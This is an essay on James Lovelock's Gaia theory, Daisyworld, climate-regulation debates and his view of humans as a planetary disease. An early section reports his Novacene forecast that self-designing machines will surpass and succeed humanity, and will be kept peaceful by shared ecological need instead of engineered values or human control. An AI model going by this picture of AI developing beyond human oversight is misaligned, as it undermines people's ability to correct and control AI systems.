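# James Lovelock on humanity as a disease of the Earth and on machines as its successors

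## Lovelock, Gaia and the prediction of machine successors

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was an English chemist and inventor, best known as the originator of Gaia theory. According to this theory, living things and their surroundings (air, oceans, soil and surface rocks) form one system that keeps the Earth's surface fit for life. Lovelock wrote for decades about the place of humans in that system, and often compared them to a disease of the planet. In his last book, *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that intelligent machines would soon replace humans as the leading intelligence on Earth. He expected the machines to help keep the planet cool enough for life, because they too would need a cool planet.

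### Life and work

Lovelock grew up in Brixton, then a poor part of south London, and attended a Quaker Sunday school. His family could not afford to send him to university, so he worked for a photographic chemist and studied chemistry in the evenings at Birkbeck College. During the Second World War he registered as a conscientious objector, took a degree at Manchester and joined the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where he stayed for twenty years. The science writer John Gribbin recounts, in Scientific American's *In Memoriam*, that the institute told him to study how heat affects skin by exposing shaved rabbits to it, and that he burned his own arm instead. He also froze hamsters and tried to revive them. His work there involved physiology as much as chemistry, and he later used physiological terms to explain the Earth.

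In 1957 he made his most important invention, the electron capture detector, a small device that picks up minute traces of certain compounds in the air. Researchers used it in the 1960s to document the worldwide spread of pesticides such as DDT. According to Watson and Whitfield's *A tribute to James Lovelock* (2023), he used it himself in the 1970s to show that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators, had spread through the whole atmosphere. But he misjudged what that meant, and testified to the US Congress on behalf of the manufacturer DuPont that the gases posed no imminent threat to the ozone layer.

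Lovelock gave up his salaried post in 1961 and from then on called himself an independent scientist. Clarke and Dutreuil (2022) describe him as a busy consultant in *Introduction*, their opening chapter to his letters with the biologist Lynn Margulis. His clients included NASA, Shell, Hewlett-Packard and the British secret service, though he encouraged the idea, suggested by the phrase "independent scientist", that he was a recluse. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1974 for work that did not yet include Gaia.

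### From Mars to the Earth's atmosphere

NASA invited Lovelock in 1961 to advise on instruments at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Biologists there were planning to look for life on Mars with an automated laboratory that would land and test whether anything in the soil would grow in a nutrient broth. Lovelock doubted the plan because Martian organisms might have a different biochemistry and the craft might land on a barren spot. He proposed analysing the atmosphere instead, since winds mix it and so a sample from one place represents the whole planet.

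The proposal relied on chemical equilibrium, the state in which the gases in a mixture have no further tendency to react with one another. The atmosphere of a lifeless planet should be close to equilibrium, with small departures caused by sunlight. Organisms take some gases from the air as raw material and release others as waste, so a planet with abundant life should have an atmosphere far from equilibrium.

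Hitchcock and Lovelock (1967) tested the reasoning on the one planet known to have life. Dian Hitchcock was a philosopher and systems analyst whom a NASA contractor employed to assess the proposed experiments. Their best evidence was methane. The Earth's air contains about 1.5 parts per million of it alongside 21 per cent oxygen, and oxygen destroys methane. The steps of the calculation were these:

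- Above each square centimetre of ground there are about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ molecules of methane.
- If a molecule lasts no more than 1,000 years before it oxidises, then about 10⁹ molecules per square centimetre must disappear every second, and something must replace them.
- Each oxidation uses up at least three atoms of oxygen, which makes some 3 × 10⁹ atoms per second.
- The only lifeless source of oxygen then under discussion, the splitting of water vapour by sunlight, supplies about 1.2 × 10⁷ atoms per second.

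Oxygen therefore needs a source at least a hundred times stronger than sunlight acting on water, and methane needs a source of its own. Living things account for both. French astronomers reported in 1965 that the atmosphere of Mars, by contrast, was mostly carbon dioxide and close to equilibrium. Lovelock concluded that the planet was probably dead, which NASA did not want to hear.

In *The Evolving Gaia Theory*, a lecture he gave in Tokyo, Lovelock (1992) recalled the further step that the idea of Gaia required. One afternoon at the laboratory in 1965, it struck him that the Earth's air is stable as well as peculiar. Its gases react and turn over continually, yet their proportions change only slowly. He thought this constancy needed an active control system that included living organisms. Astrophysicists then told him that the sun had grown about 25 per cent brighter since life began, and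 he came to suspect that something was regulating the climate as well.

Gases out of equilibrium, such as methane, are evidence that life changes the air. A reader can accept this and still reject the much stronger claim that some regulating process keeps the air within limits. Lovelock (1979) conceded in *Gaia* that the two claims were far apart. To support the stronger one, he relied on the long record of a habitable climate, which he thought too improbable to be luck.

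### Hitchcock, Margulis and Golding

Accounts differ on how much of this was Hitchcock's work. In his 1979 book, Lovelock wrote that the idea of atmospheric analysis appealed to her and that they developed it together. In his biography of Lovelock, excerpted in Mother Jones as *The Secret Affair That Bloomed Gaia Theory*, the journalist Jonathan Watts gives her a larger role. Hitchcock and Lovelock were colleagues and, for a time, lovers. She told Watts that she had hardly let Lovelock put a word into the 1967 paper.

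Documents from the time partly support her account. Hitchcock (1965), a progress report to NASA for that summer, contains an early draft of the joint paper with her name first. The draft credits its starting point, that the physics and chemistry of a planet can reveal life, to an article that Lovelock had just published alone. A letter she sent him in December 1966 is stronger evidence. It describes the atmosphere as an internal environment that the planet's living things maintain for their own wellbeing, which is very nearly the Gaia hypothesis. Clarke and Dutreuil find the first written formulation in a note that Lovelock prepared for Shell, also in 1966. It seems fairest to say that the two reached the idea in conversation and that Lovelock carried it on alone after he broke off contact with her around 1967.

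Lynn Margulis (1938–2011) was an American biologist who had correctly argued that complex cells arose from the merger of simpler ones. She wrote to Lovelock in 1970 with questions about the gases that microbes release. He knew atmospheric chemistry but little about bacteria, apart from those that cause disease. She taught him about the variety of bacterial metabolism and the amount of gas it produces, and pressed him to read geologists' work on the Earth's deep past. She always credited him with the idea of Gaia. When he invited her to co-sign the 1972 article in which the word "Gaia" first appeared in print, she declined because she had not yet worked through the methane argument for herself. They later published nine papers together.

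The novelist William Golding, who lived in the same Wiltshire village as Lovelock, suggested the name Gaia when Lovelock described the idea to him. Gaia is the Greek goddess of the Earth. Lovelock dated the suggestion to 1970 in *The Earth as a Living Organism* (1988), but elsewhere to the late 1960s. The name brought the idea to a large public but also made it easy to mistake for a religion.

### What the theory means

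Gaia theory depends on feedback, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. An oven with a thermostat is a simple example. A switch turns the heater on when the oven cools below the chosen temperature and off when it gets too hot. This is negative feedback, which damps change. Positive feedback amplifies change, as when warming melts snow and the darker ground beneath absorbs more sunlight, which causes further warming.

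Self-regulation, or homeostasis, is the tendency of a system to hold some quantity within limits through feedback, which requires no purpose or planning. The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C by sweating, shivering and changing the flow of blood to the skin. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, pointed out that a person's core temperature stays constant while the surroundings range from 0 to 45°C. The body is a better comparison for Gaia than an oven is, because it regulates its temperature without anyone choosing the setting.

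Lovelock often went further and called the Earth a living organism. Margulis objected that no single organism can live entirely on its own waste, whereas the Earth's living things as a whole recycle nearly everything they use. Gaia theory requires only a planet-wide system that regulates itself, which need not be an organism.

Lovelock changed his mind about what regulates the Earth. In the first version of the hypothesis, life regulates the climate and the composition of the air "at an optimum for itself". In Tokyo in 1992 he called that statement wrong and proposed instead that the whole system of life and its material environment regulates itself "at a state comfortable for the organisms". In this version, rocks, air and oceans are part of the system that does the regulating, rather than a passive planet controlled by life. Conditions also need only be tolerable, rather than the best possible.

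Lovelock presented the correction as a matter of careful wording, and insisted that he and Margulis had never imagined a conscious Gaia. That may well be true, but their critics had reason to object. The 1974 paper describes the atmosphere as "a contrivance specifically constituted for a set of purposes", which is hard to read without thinking of a designer. Lovelock (1989) had already admitted that the early papers were sometimes more poetic than scientific. By then he also had Daisyworld, a mathematical model built with Andrew Watson in which daisies stabilise a planet's temperature without any foresight. However, according to The Conversation's *James Lovelock*, most scientists remain sceptical that the real Earth regulates itself as an organism does.

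### The books

Lovelock wrote about Gaia for general readers over forty years, and his opinion of humanity's prospects moved a good deal in that time. Seven books matter here:

- *Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth* (1979) is the first full account of the hypothesis, with humans as one partner among many in the system.
- *The Ages of Gaia* (1988) restates it as a theory, with Daisyworld and with the geological history that Margulis had urged on him.
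- *Gaia: The Practical Science of Planetary Medicine* (1991) treats the Earth as a doctor's patient and humans as its complaint.
- *The Revenge of Gaia* (2006) is a warning that global heating has put the system in crisis, and a plea for nuclear power.
- *The Vanishing Face of Gaia* (2009) is a bleaker warning, more concerned with surviving a hot Earth than with preventing one.
- *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014) is a partial retreat, in which he thought that people could live with the expected warming.
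- *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019) contains the prediction that machines will succeed us.

The last of these began as a text of 55,000 words that Lovelock delivered when he was close to his hundredth birthday and that baffled his publisher, as Bryan Appleyard relates in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*. Appleyard, a journalist who had known Lovelock since 1988, spent three months shortening, clarifying and reorganising it. The ideas are Lovelock's, but it would be unwise to rely much on the exact wording of a single sentence.

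### The prediction

Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract adapted from the book, contains the core of the forecast. Lovelock predicted that new beings will design and build themselves out of the artificial intelligence systems that people have already made, and that they will soon be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than humans. He named the coming age the Novacene. It follows the Anthropocene, in which humans change the whole planet, and which he dated from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. He did not expect a war between people and machines, because both will need protection from the heat of a sun that is growing hotter, and the machines will depend, at least at first, on the organic world to keep the Earth cool. He thought they might come to regard humans much as humans regard plants, as slow creatures worth keeping in a garden.

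Lovelock called these beings cyborgs. By a cyborg he meant an organism "as self-sufficient as one of us but made of engineered materials", of any size from a microbe to an elephant. He attributed this sense to Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the term in 1960, but they had in mind human beings with technical additions that would let them live in space. Their meaning is closer to the popular one, in which a cyborg is part flesh and part machine. The "organism" in the word attracted Lovelock. He held that the machines would be products of Darwinian evolution just as we are, with humans as their parents. In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* he even called them biological entities, which fits his definition only if "biological" refers to how they arise and not to what they consist of. Elsewhere he more simply contrasted organic life, which is carbon-based, with electronic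 life.

Lovelock hoped that ecology would lead advanced machines to spare humanity. Many others who share that hope look to engineers, who might give the machines good values or keep them under control. Lovelock argued that the machines will share a planet with us as the sun grows hotter, and that the organic world will be worth more to them alive than dead. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote. Whether he is right depends on what is true of both the Earth and the machines.

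## Does life regulate the Earth's climate?

On the Earth's side, Lovelock's prediction depends on how far living things control the climate. The word "Gaia" covers at least three claims about this, which he did not always keep apart:

- The weak claim is that life strongly affects its environment, including the air and the temperature of the surface.
- The middle claim is that living things and their surroundings form a coupled system that tends to stabilise itself when something disturbs it.
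- The strong claim is that life keeps conditions good for life.

Few scientists dispute the weak claim. James Kirchner, an Earth scientist at Berkeley, accepted it without reservation in *The Gaia Hypothesis* (2003), after fourteen years of criticising Gaia theory in print. He also agreed that coupled systems can regulate themselves, but denied that organisms generally make the Earth more stable or generally change it to their own advantage. Stability and benefit to life are separate matters, since a planet could be very stable at a temperature that suits almost nothing, and organisms could improve their surroundings for a while in a way that makes a later collapse more likely.

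Lovelock's arguments depend on different claims. The methane argument from his work on Mars depends only on the weak claim. His comparison of humans to a disease depends on the middle claim, because a disease upsets something that was regulating itself. His prediction that machines will want to keep living things depends on a specific, quantitative form of the weak claim, that life makes the planet much cooler than it would otherwise be. It also depends on the middle claim, because life must keep the planet cooler as the sun brightens.

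### Natural selection and Daisyworld

The first serious objection came from evolutionary biology. In 1981 the biochemist Ford Doolittle argued that organisms could regulate the climate only through foresight and planning, which they do not have. Richard Dawkins added that natural selection could not have built a self-regulating planet, since planets do not breed and there is no population of rival Earths to select from. A plant that cooled the planet would also have to use its own energy to produce a benefit that its competitors shared.

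In a 2003 essay for *Nature*, Lovelock wrote that he had come to think the biologists were right about selection, but that something still kept the Earth habitable. His answer was Daisyworld, a model in which daisies regulate their planet's temperature as a by-product of growing where they grow best.

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, imagined a cloudless planet with a slowly brightening sun. Its ground reflects half the light that falls on it, so its albedo (the fraction of light a surface reflects) is 0.5. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25 and white ones 0.75. Five equations describe the planet:

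- Planetary albedo is an average weighted by area: A = 0.5g + 0.25b + 0.75w, where g, b and w are the fractions of the surface under bare ground, black daisies and white daisies.
- The planet radiates as much heat as it absorbs: SL(1 − A) = σT⁴. Here S is 917 watts per square metre, L is the brightness of the sun relative to a standard value of 1, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the temperature in kelvins.
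- Each kind of daisy has its own local temperature, which differs from the planet's by 20(A − a) degrees, where a is the albedo of that daisy. Black patches are therefore warmer than white ones.
- The growth rate is β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − t)², where t is the local temperature in °C. It peaks at 22.5°C and falls to zero at 5°C and 40°C.
- Daisies spread over bare ground and die at a fixed rate of 0.3, so the black area changes at the rate b(gβ − 0.3), and the white area likewise.

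S is more than twice the sunlight that an average square metre of the Earth receives, because Daisyworld has almost no greenhouse effect to warm it.

With no daisies, the planet is at about 27°C when L is 1 and about 41°C when L is 1.2. At L = 1.2 the planet receives 1,100 watts per square metre, and a surface at 22.5°C radiates 432, so the planet would have to reflect about 61 per cent of the light to stay at that temperature. White daisies on roughly 43 per cent of otherwise bare ground would be enough.

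The daisies get close to this result without any target. When their areas have stopped changing, gβ must equal 0.3 for both colours, so both must be growing at the same rate. The black patches are always 10°C warmer than the white ones. Since the growth curve is symmetrical, the two can only grow equally fast if they are on either side of the peak, with black at 27.5°C and white at 17.5°C. These local temperatures stay fixed however bright the sun is, as does the total area of daisies, at about 67 per cent of the planet. Only the proportions change:

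| Brightness of the sun (L) | Bare planet | Planet with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11°C | 25°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27°C | 22°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 41°C | 20°C | 10% | 57% |

The planet thus cools slightly as its sun brightens. Watson and Lovelock proved that this follows from the equations and called it rather surprising.

Daisies can regulate the planet's temperature only within limits. In *Daisyworld*, a review of the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) report that both colours of daisy survive while solar luminosity, L, is between 0.75 and 1.38. Above that range only white daisies remain, and the planet begins to warm. Near L = 1.56, when the mean temperature is about 31°C, the heat slows their growth so much that they cover less ground. The darker soil this exposes absorbs more sunlight, which kills more daisies until none are left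 and the temperature jumps to about 62°C. White daisies cannot spread again until L falls below about 1.22. A regulated system can therefore look healthy until shortly before it fails, and its failure can be hard to reverse. Lovelock's later warnings about the Earth often follow this pattern.

### How much Daisyworld proves

Daisyworld refutes Doolittle's objection as he first put it, because it regulates its temperature without foresight. It does not show that real organisms are likely to do the same. Wood and colleagues point out that each daisy changes its own patch in the same direction as it changes the whole planet, so selection among daisies directly favours regulation. They call this a special case that is not common in nature. By contrast, a microbe that releases a gas changes the air for its rivals as much as for itself.

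Watson and Lovelock had foreseen part of this difficulty. In one run they put white clouds over the black daisies, so that these warm plants cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones went on stabilising the temperature because of their peaked growth curve. Whichever way organisms push the temperature, they eventually make further growth harder. All living things have a peaked growth curve, which makes this a better argument for Gaia than the competition between colours. It still assumes that one temperature suits all the important organisms, and that they can change the climate faster than they can adapt to it.

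Later versions of Daisyworld give mixed results. Ackland, in *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld*, added grey daisies that have the same albedo as the soil and so do nothing to regulate the temperature. They can take over completely, leaving the temperature to follow the sun's output, but by the model's equations this happens only while the bare planet would be between 20°C and 25°C. Outside that range black or white daisies have an advantage again, which supports Lovelock's claim that Daisyworld tolerates cheats.

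Adding geography to Daisyworld weakens its regulation more. Neuwirth, Peck and Simonovic (2014), in *Modeling structural change in spatial system dynamics*, let daisies spread only into neighbouring ground and put barren land in their way. When the sun brightened by a tenth, the planet cooled in the original model but warmed in the spatial version. But Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that mutation and selection can widen the range of regulation, and in Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), *Exo-Daisy World*, the planet behaves on average much like the original even when its star's brightness varies at random.

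The model therefore shows that the middle claim is possible. Watson and Lovelock themselves called any extrapolation from it to the Earth "rather tenuous", and Lovelock said in 2003 that he had never meant the model as a blueprint.

### Rock weathering and a lifeless Earth

Black and white daisies regulate the temperature in Lovelock's Daisyworld model, but most of his case for biological cooling on the real Earth, including in *Novacene*, relies on carbon dioxide. The gas dissolves in rainwater to form a weak acid, which slowly breaks down silicate rock. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they become limestone. In outline, calcium silicate and carbon dioxide turn into calcium carbonate and silica. Volcanoes later return the carbon dioxide to the air.

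Walker, Hays and Kasting (1981) proposed that this cycle acts as a thermostat. Kasting (2019) explains that when the climate cools, weathering slows, so carbon dioxide builds up and warms the surface again. Warming has the opposite effect. The thermostat does not require life, so a sterile planet with rain, volcanoes and silicate rock could have one.

Lovelock added that organisms make rock weathering much faster. Plant roots and soil microbes release acids and carbon dioxide, and soil holds water against the rock. In 1982 he and Michael Whitfield argued that weathering without life was too slow to explain how little carbon dioxide the air now contains. They also predicted that weathering would speed up as warmth made organisms grow faster. If that is right, life helps stabilize the Earth's temperature as well as lowering it.

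David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk made the first well-known estimates of how much life cools the Earth by speeding up weathering in 1989. They defined the biotic enhancement of weathering as the rate with life divided by the rate without it, at the same temperature and level of carbon dioxide. They calculated that if life speeds up weathering 10, 100 or 1,000 times, a lifeless Earth would be about 15, 30 or 45°C warmer than the present one.

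A rough balance shows where such figures come from. Volcanoes emit carbon dioxide at much the same rate whether or not the planet has life, and over long periods the rocks must take up as much as the volcanoes emit. Suppose that life disappears and weathering slows a hundredfold. Carbon dioxide then accumulates until the extra heat and the extra gas have together made up for the missing factor of 100. Suppose also that:

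- weathering speeds up by a factor of 2.7 for every 14°C of warming
- it rises with the 0.3 power of the carbon dioxide concentration
- each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 3°C.

The lifeless planet would then be about 33°C warmer. The power of 0.3 is very uncertain, however. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham and colleagues, 2024) notes that the data allow anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Raising the power alone across that range reduces the warming from about 39°C to about 16°C.

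How much life speeds up weathering is also uncertain. In his 1992 Tokyo lecture, Lovelock said the two scientists had shown the factor to be 1,000, but that was the top of the range they calculated. In *Habitability for Complex Life*, Schwartzman and Volk (2014) put the present factor at roughly 100, based on field studies and experiments, and said it had increased progressively. In *Biotic Enhancement of Weathering over the Past 3.7 Billion Years*, Retallack (2022) tried to trace that history from the rate at which ancient soils lost their nutrients. He too attributes the thermostat to evolutionary advances in weathering by organisms.

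A reasonable reading is that without life the Earth's average temperature would be a few tens of degrees higher, perhaps 30–50°C instead of about 15°C. That would be too hot for most plants and animals, though not for many microbes. This large effect strongly supports the weak claim.

It gives less support to the middle claim. Much of the stabilising comes from chemistry that would work without organisms, and the biological part can fail as the white daisies do. When heat begins to kill plants, weathering slows just when it is most needed.

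*Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (Tyrrell, 2020) also lists several doubts about the thermostat itself. Field studies suggest that weathering depends heavily on the supply of fresh rock as well as on climate, and its rate seems not to have fallen as the Earth cooled over the past 66 million years. After a sudden warming 56 million years ago, the burial of organic carbon may have done more than weathering to restore the climate. Organisms produce that carbon, so this would still be a Gaian mechanism. In a model that Dominik Hülse and Andy Ridgwell described in *Science* in 2025, however, warming washes more nutrients into the sea, plankton bury more carbon, and the Earth can cool well below its starting temperature.

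### Kirchner on testing the theory

Kirchner argued that Gaia theory has meant too many things to be testable as a whole. He listed seven statements of it from three decades, some about constant conditions, some about optimal conditions and some only about habitable ones. He warned that supporters of such a flexible theory will always find confirming examples, because they can reinterpret either the theory or the observations.

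In reply to such complaints, Lovelock published a table of ten predictions and their results in his 2003 essay. The Viking landers had confirmed that Mars was lifeless, and ships had found the gases that carry sulphur and iodine from sea to land, but both successes concern the weak claim. Another prediction was that rock weathering regulates the climate. The result listed for it is that microorganisms greatly increase the rate of weathering, which is evidence that life influences weathering but does not show that it regulates the climate.

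Kirchner preferred to derive predictions from the middle and strong claims and compare them with data. His main results were these:

- Carbon dioxide in the air had risen by about 35 per cent since pre-industrial times, and carbon uptake by life on land by only about 2 per cent. A change of 3–4 per cent in the natural flows between air, land and sea would have prevented the rise.
- One review estimated that biological feedbacks would enlarge human-made warming, with a gain of 0.08 to 0.44. Acting alone, feedbacks of that size would add between 9 and about 80 per cent to the original warming.
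- Antarctic ice cores show that carbon dioxide, methane and dimethyl sulphide, a gas from ocean algae that helps clouds to form, all made the ice ages colder and the warm periods warmer.

The dimethyl sulphide result was awkward for Lovelock, who had helped to propose in the 1980s that algae cool the Earth by making clouds when it gets too warm. The ice cores suggest that this thermostat is "hooked up backwards", as Kirchner put it, so that algae cool the Earth more when it is already cold.

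Kirchner also found a conflict between the middle and strong claims. When organisms improve their surroundings, they multiply and improve those surroundings further, which is positive feedback. In many cases life therefore cannot both benefit itself and hold conditions steady. The argument works against Gaia as a general law, but less well against particular mechanisms. Black daisies on a cold planet begin with this kind of runaway growth, but stop spreading when the planet is warm enough.

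Lovelock answered that physiological systems only need to be good enough. A person's core temperature can range from 35 to 40°C, and the temperature of the hands and feet can vary far more. By his figures, the Earth's average temperature had stayed between 11 and 16°C for ten million years. He compared the present warm period to a fever, in which positive feedback temporarily takes over.

This reply has some force, but if steady temperatures are evidence of regulation and unsteady ones are evidence of a fever, no temperature record can count against the theory. A better defence is that rock weathering acts over hundreds of thousands of years, so Kirchner's figures for the industrial era do not test it. Those figures do show that nothing in Gaia will cancel human emissions within a human lifetime, as Lovelock came to insist.

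### When life makes things worse

The palaeontologist Peter Ward collected cases against the strong claim in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to release oxygen, which poisoned many organisms and probably destroyed the methane that kept the planet warm. Ice may then have reached the tropics. During some later mass extinctions, bacteria in stagnant seas gave off toxic hydrogen sulphide. Kirchner gives the present-day example of plankton, which have stripped most of the surface ocean of nutrients and so limited their own growth.

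Such cases disprove the idea that life always keeps conditions good for life. Lovelock could accept that, since by 2003 he allowed for losers, extinctions and catastrophes "internal or external", and claimed only that life as a whole benefits in the long term. The middle claim can still hold if the system recovers, though life may contribute little to the recovery. Geologists generally think the Earth escaped its deepest freezes because volcanoes went on emitting carbon dioxide while ice kept the rocks from absorbing it.

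Toby Tyrrell, an Earth system scientist at Southampton, reviewed the whole case in *On Gaia* (2013). He examined three claims Lovelock offered as evidence: that the Earth suits life well, that life has transformed the air, and that conditions have stayed stable over geological time. He thought only the transformation of the air was well established. Ice ages are colder than suits most organisms, nitrogen is scarce in forms they can use, and past climates varied a good deal. He concluded that life and the environment have changed each other without any overall tendency to improve or stabilise conditions. His arguments are strong against the strong claim but weaker against the middle one, because evidence about ancient temperatures is thin and nobody has agreed how much variation a regulated planet may show.

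### Luck and observer selection

Andrew Watson, who developed Daisyworld with Lovelock, later pointed out a flaw in the argument that Earth could not have stayed habitable for so long by luck. Intelligent observers take a very long time to evolve, so they can only exist on planets that have stayed habitable that long. If most planets with life soon freeze or boil and a few survive by chance, all observers will live on those few and see a record like ours. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

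The Earth's survival therefore does not show that living planets usually regulate themselves. Tyrrell recalls in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that he was "shot down" at a meeting of mainly Earth scientists for suggesting that chance played a role. He then built a simulation to measure how large that role might be.

Tyrrell represented each planet by its surface temperature alone. A planet stays habitable while this is between −10°C and 60°C. A set of random feedbacks determines whether the planet tends to warm or cool at each temperature, and how fast. By chance, some planets have a zone of stability and others have runaway heating or cooling. Each planet also has a random long-term trend, which represents changes such as a brightening star, and random shocks, which represent events such as eruptions and asteroid impacts. Over three billion years, a typical planet undergoes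 about 12,000 small shocks of around 2°C, 220 medium ones of around 8°C and two or three large ones of around 32°C.

He generated 100,000 planets and ran each of them 100 times, with the same feedbacks but new shocks and a new starting temperature each time. Only 1.45 per cent of the ten million runs stayed habitable to the end. Some 8,710 planets stayed habitable at least once, and one did so every time. A planet that survived one run had a 39 per cent chance of surviving another.

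In separate tests, a planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, and one that Tyrrell designed to be as stable as possible succeeded in all of them. Both feedback and luck mattered in all 37 variants of the model.

Tyrrell concludes that a planet like ours might easily have failed, because 39 per cent is well below 100. But 39 per cent is also about 27 times the average success rate. In his simulated universe, a planet that has lasted three billion years very probably has some stabilising feedback, which is part of what Lovelock said.

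Tyrrell's model does not show whether that feedback comes from life, because it includes only the total effect, without specifying its origin. It also assumes that planets have no general tendency towards stability, which a defender of Gaia would dispute for living planets.

Observer selection also doesn't weaken the direct evidence that life cools the Earth, because scientists can measure how much plants speed up weathering without relying on the Earth's long survival as evidence. The case for biological cooling is therefore stronger than the case for a self-regulating planet.

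### Selection by survival

In 2014 Doolittle himself, who had begun the argument in 1981, proposed that Gaia could be a product of a kind of selection even though planets do not reproduce. Selection in the ordinary sense favours things that leave more copies. He argued that survival alone can have a similar effect, because even among systems that never reproduce, those with stabilising features last longer and so have more time to acquire further ones.

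In 2018, Timothy Lenton and colleagues added a version that works on a single planet, which they called sequential selection. If a planet's organisms push its climate into a harmful state, most of them die, a few survive in refuges, and a new arrangement of life and environment takes over. Because harmful arrangements soon destroy themselves while harmless ones last, an observer at a random moment is likely to find the planet in a stable state. This explains how Ward's catastrophes and long periods of calm could belong to the same history. The mechanism requires that some life survive every catastrophe.

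Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, simulated the early stage of such a history. Their microbes eat some gases and excrete others, and each gas either warms or cools the planet. The geochemistry does not regulate temperature by itself, so any regulation must come from the microbes. More than 70 per cent of the planets would have become too hot without life. Under suitable conditions, the microbes generally kept their planets habitable. On some planets they either died out quickly or survived indefinitely, a pattern that researchers call a Gaian bottleneck. The outcome depended heavily on the planet's geochemistry, which the microbes could not control.

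Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, object that selection by survival alone leads back to observer selection, the idea that we see a Gaia because otherwise we would not be here. They offer a theory with more content, entropic Gaia, in which planets with life tend statistically to become more stable and more habitable with time, although any one of them may have an unstable history. The mechanism is sequential selection with memory. After a collapse, the next ecosystem starts from the surviving species, which form a larger and more varied stock than the first organisms did, so it is likely to be more diverse and therefore more stable.

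They tested the idea in a model in which species help or harm one another and also warm or cool the planet at random. All species prefer a temperature of 100 in arbitrary units and cannot adapt to a different one. In one set of 1,000 runs, the planet without life would have been at 105, where relations between species are at only 14 per cent of full strength. About 9 per cent of the runs had ended in extinction after 100,000 generations, compared with 3 per cent when the planet began at the preferred temperature.

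The share of cool planets also rose among the surviving runs, so hot planets must have been turning into cool ones. Survival alone would have improved the average only because the hot runs died. This evidence of cooling is now the best theoretical support for the strong claim, if the claim is read as a statistical tendency with many exceptions.

The theory relies heavily on the assumptions that diverse ecosystems are more stable, which ecologists have long debated, and that every species prefers the same temperature, as in Daisyworld. Arthur and Nicholson fixed this preference so that life could do better only by improving the planet and not by adapting to it, but organisms on the real Earth do both. Astronomers may eventually be able to test the theory by checking whether planets with signs of life occur closer to or further from their stars than physics alone would allow. Even if the theory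 is correct, it describes an average over many planets and many collapses, and the regulation it describes would do little to protect the species living through any one collapse.

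## Humanity as a disease of the planet

In his 1979 book, Lovelock treated humans as partners of the Earth's other organisms, not yet as a disease. According to *Outlook bleak for scum of the Earth* (Aldersey-Williams, 2006), he originally expected the planet to adjust painlessly to human pollution, and other scientists complained that he was giving industry an excuse to pollute. But he also wrote in the 1979 book, in a passage quoted in Spiked's *The deification of Earth* (2009), that growth in population and energy use would eventually force a choice between permanent enslavement on "the prison hulk of the spaceship Earth" and "gigadeath", after which the survivors could restore a Gaian world.

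The medical comparisons came later, and they multiplied as he lost confidence that the planet could absorb the damage.

### From expendable species to a plague of people

In 1988, in *The Earth as a Living Organism*, Lovelock proposed an addition to Darwin's theory. He argued that organisms that leave the most offspring succeed only as long as they do not harm their environment. This process requires no foresight. When an organism improves its surroundings, the improvement can spread until it benefits the whole planet, but a species that makes the environment worse "is doomed, but life goes on".

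Lovelock wrote more harshly in an article for the magazine Resurgence that year. He argued that if the Earth is a living organism, species are expendable, and the system will in time get rid of a harmful one with no more pity than a guided missile has for its target. He proposed a mild remedy, asking readers to moderate their use of "the three deadly Cs" (cars, cattle and chainsaws), and mentioned that his own family had planted about 20,000 trees.

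He was not yet willing to call humans a cancer. The journalist Kent MacDougall, in *Humans as Cancer*, points out that Lovelock's *The Ages of Gaia*, also from 1988, flatly denies that people are in any way like a tumour. Three years later, in his book on planetary medicine, Lovelock compared them both to disease-causing microbes and to the cells of a tumour. The philosopher John Gray (2002), in *Straw Dogs*, quotes the diagnosis. Humans had become numerous enough to be "a serious planetary malady", and Gaia was suffering from "Disseminated Primatemaia, a plague of people". Lovelock then listed four ways in which such an illness can end:

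- destruction of the invading organisms
- chronic infection
- destruction of the host
- symbiosis, a lasting relationship that benefits both host and invader.

The diplomat Crispin Tickell quotes the same list in his foreword to Lovelock's *The Revenge of Gaia* (2006), and adds that the question is how to achieve symbiosis. Gray thought symbiosis was the least likely of the four. He expected the planet to become less habitable for people until their numbers fell.

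In a 1992 interview with The Christian Science Monitor, *A State-of-the-Earth View*, Lovelock again named an excess of people as a key illness of the planet. But he thought the most urgent danger was the clearing of natural habitats for farming, above all in the tropical forests, and he put climate change second.

### Fever and infection

By 1995 Lovelock had a new diagnosis, which he suggested in *Human rights are not enough*, a lecture he gave in Barcelona: the Earth's normal state is an ice age, and the mild climate of the past 12,000 years is a fever. Warm periods like the present one make up only about a tenth of recent geological time. Antarctic ice from the last ice age holds about seven times as much sulphur acid as recent ice, and the air then contained less than 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Lovelock took both facts as signs that life was more abundant or more vigorous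 during the ice age.

He had also built computer models with the geoscientist Lee Kump. In these models, land plants grew best at 18°C and ocean algae flourished only in water below about 10°C, because warmer water forms a surface layer that soon runs out of nutrients. In the cold state, plants and algae kept the climate steady. A little more sunlight was enough to push the system into a warm state with positive feedback. Lovelock compared this with the start of a fever, when a person stops sweating and begins to shiver.

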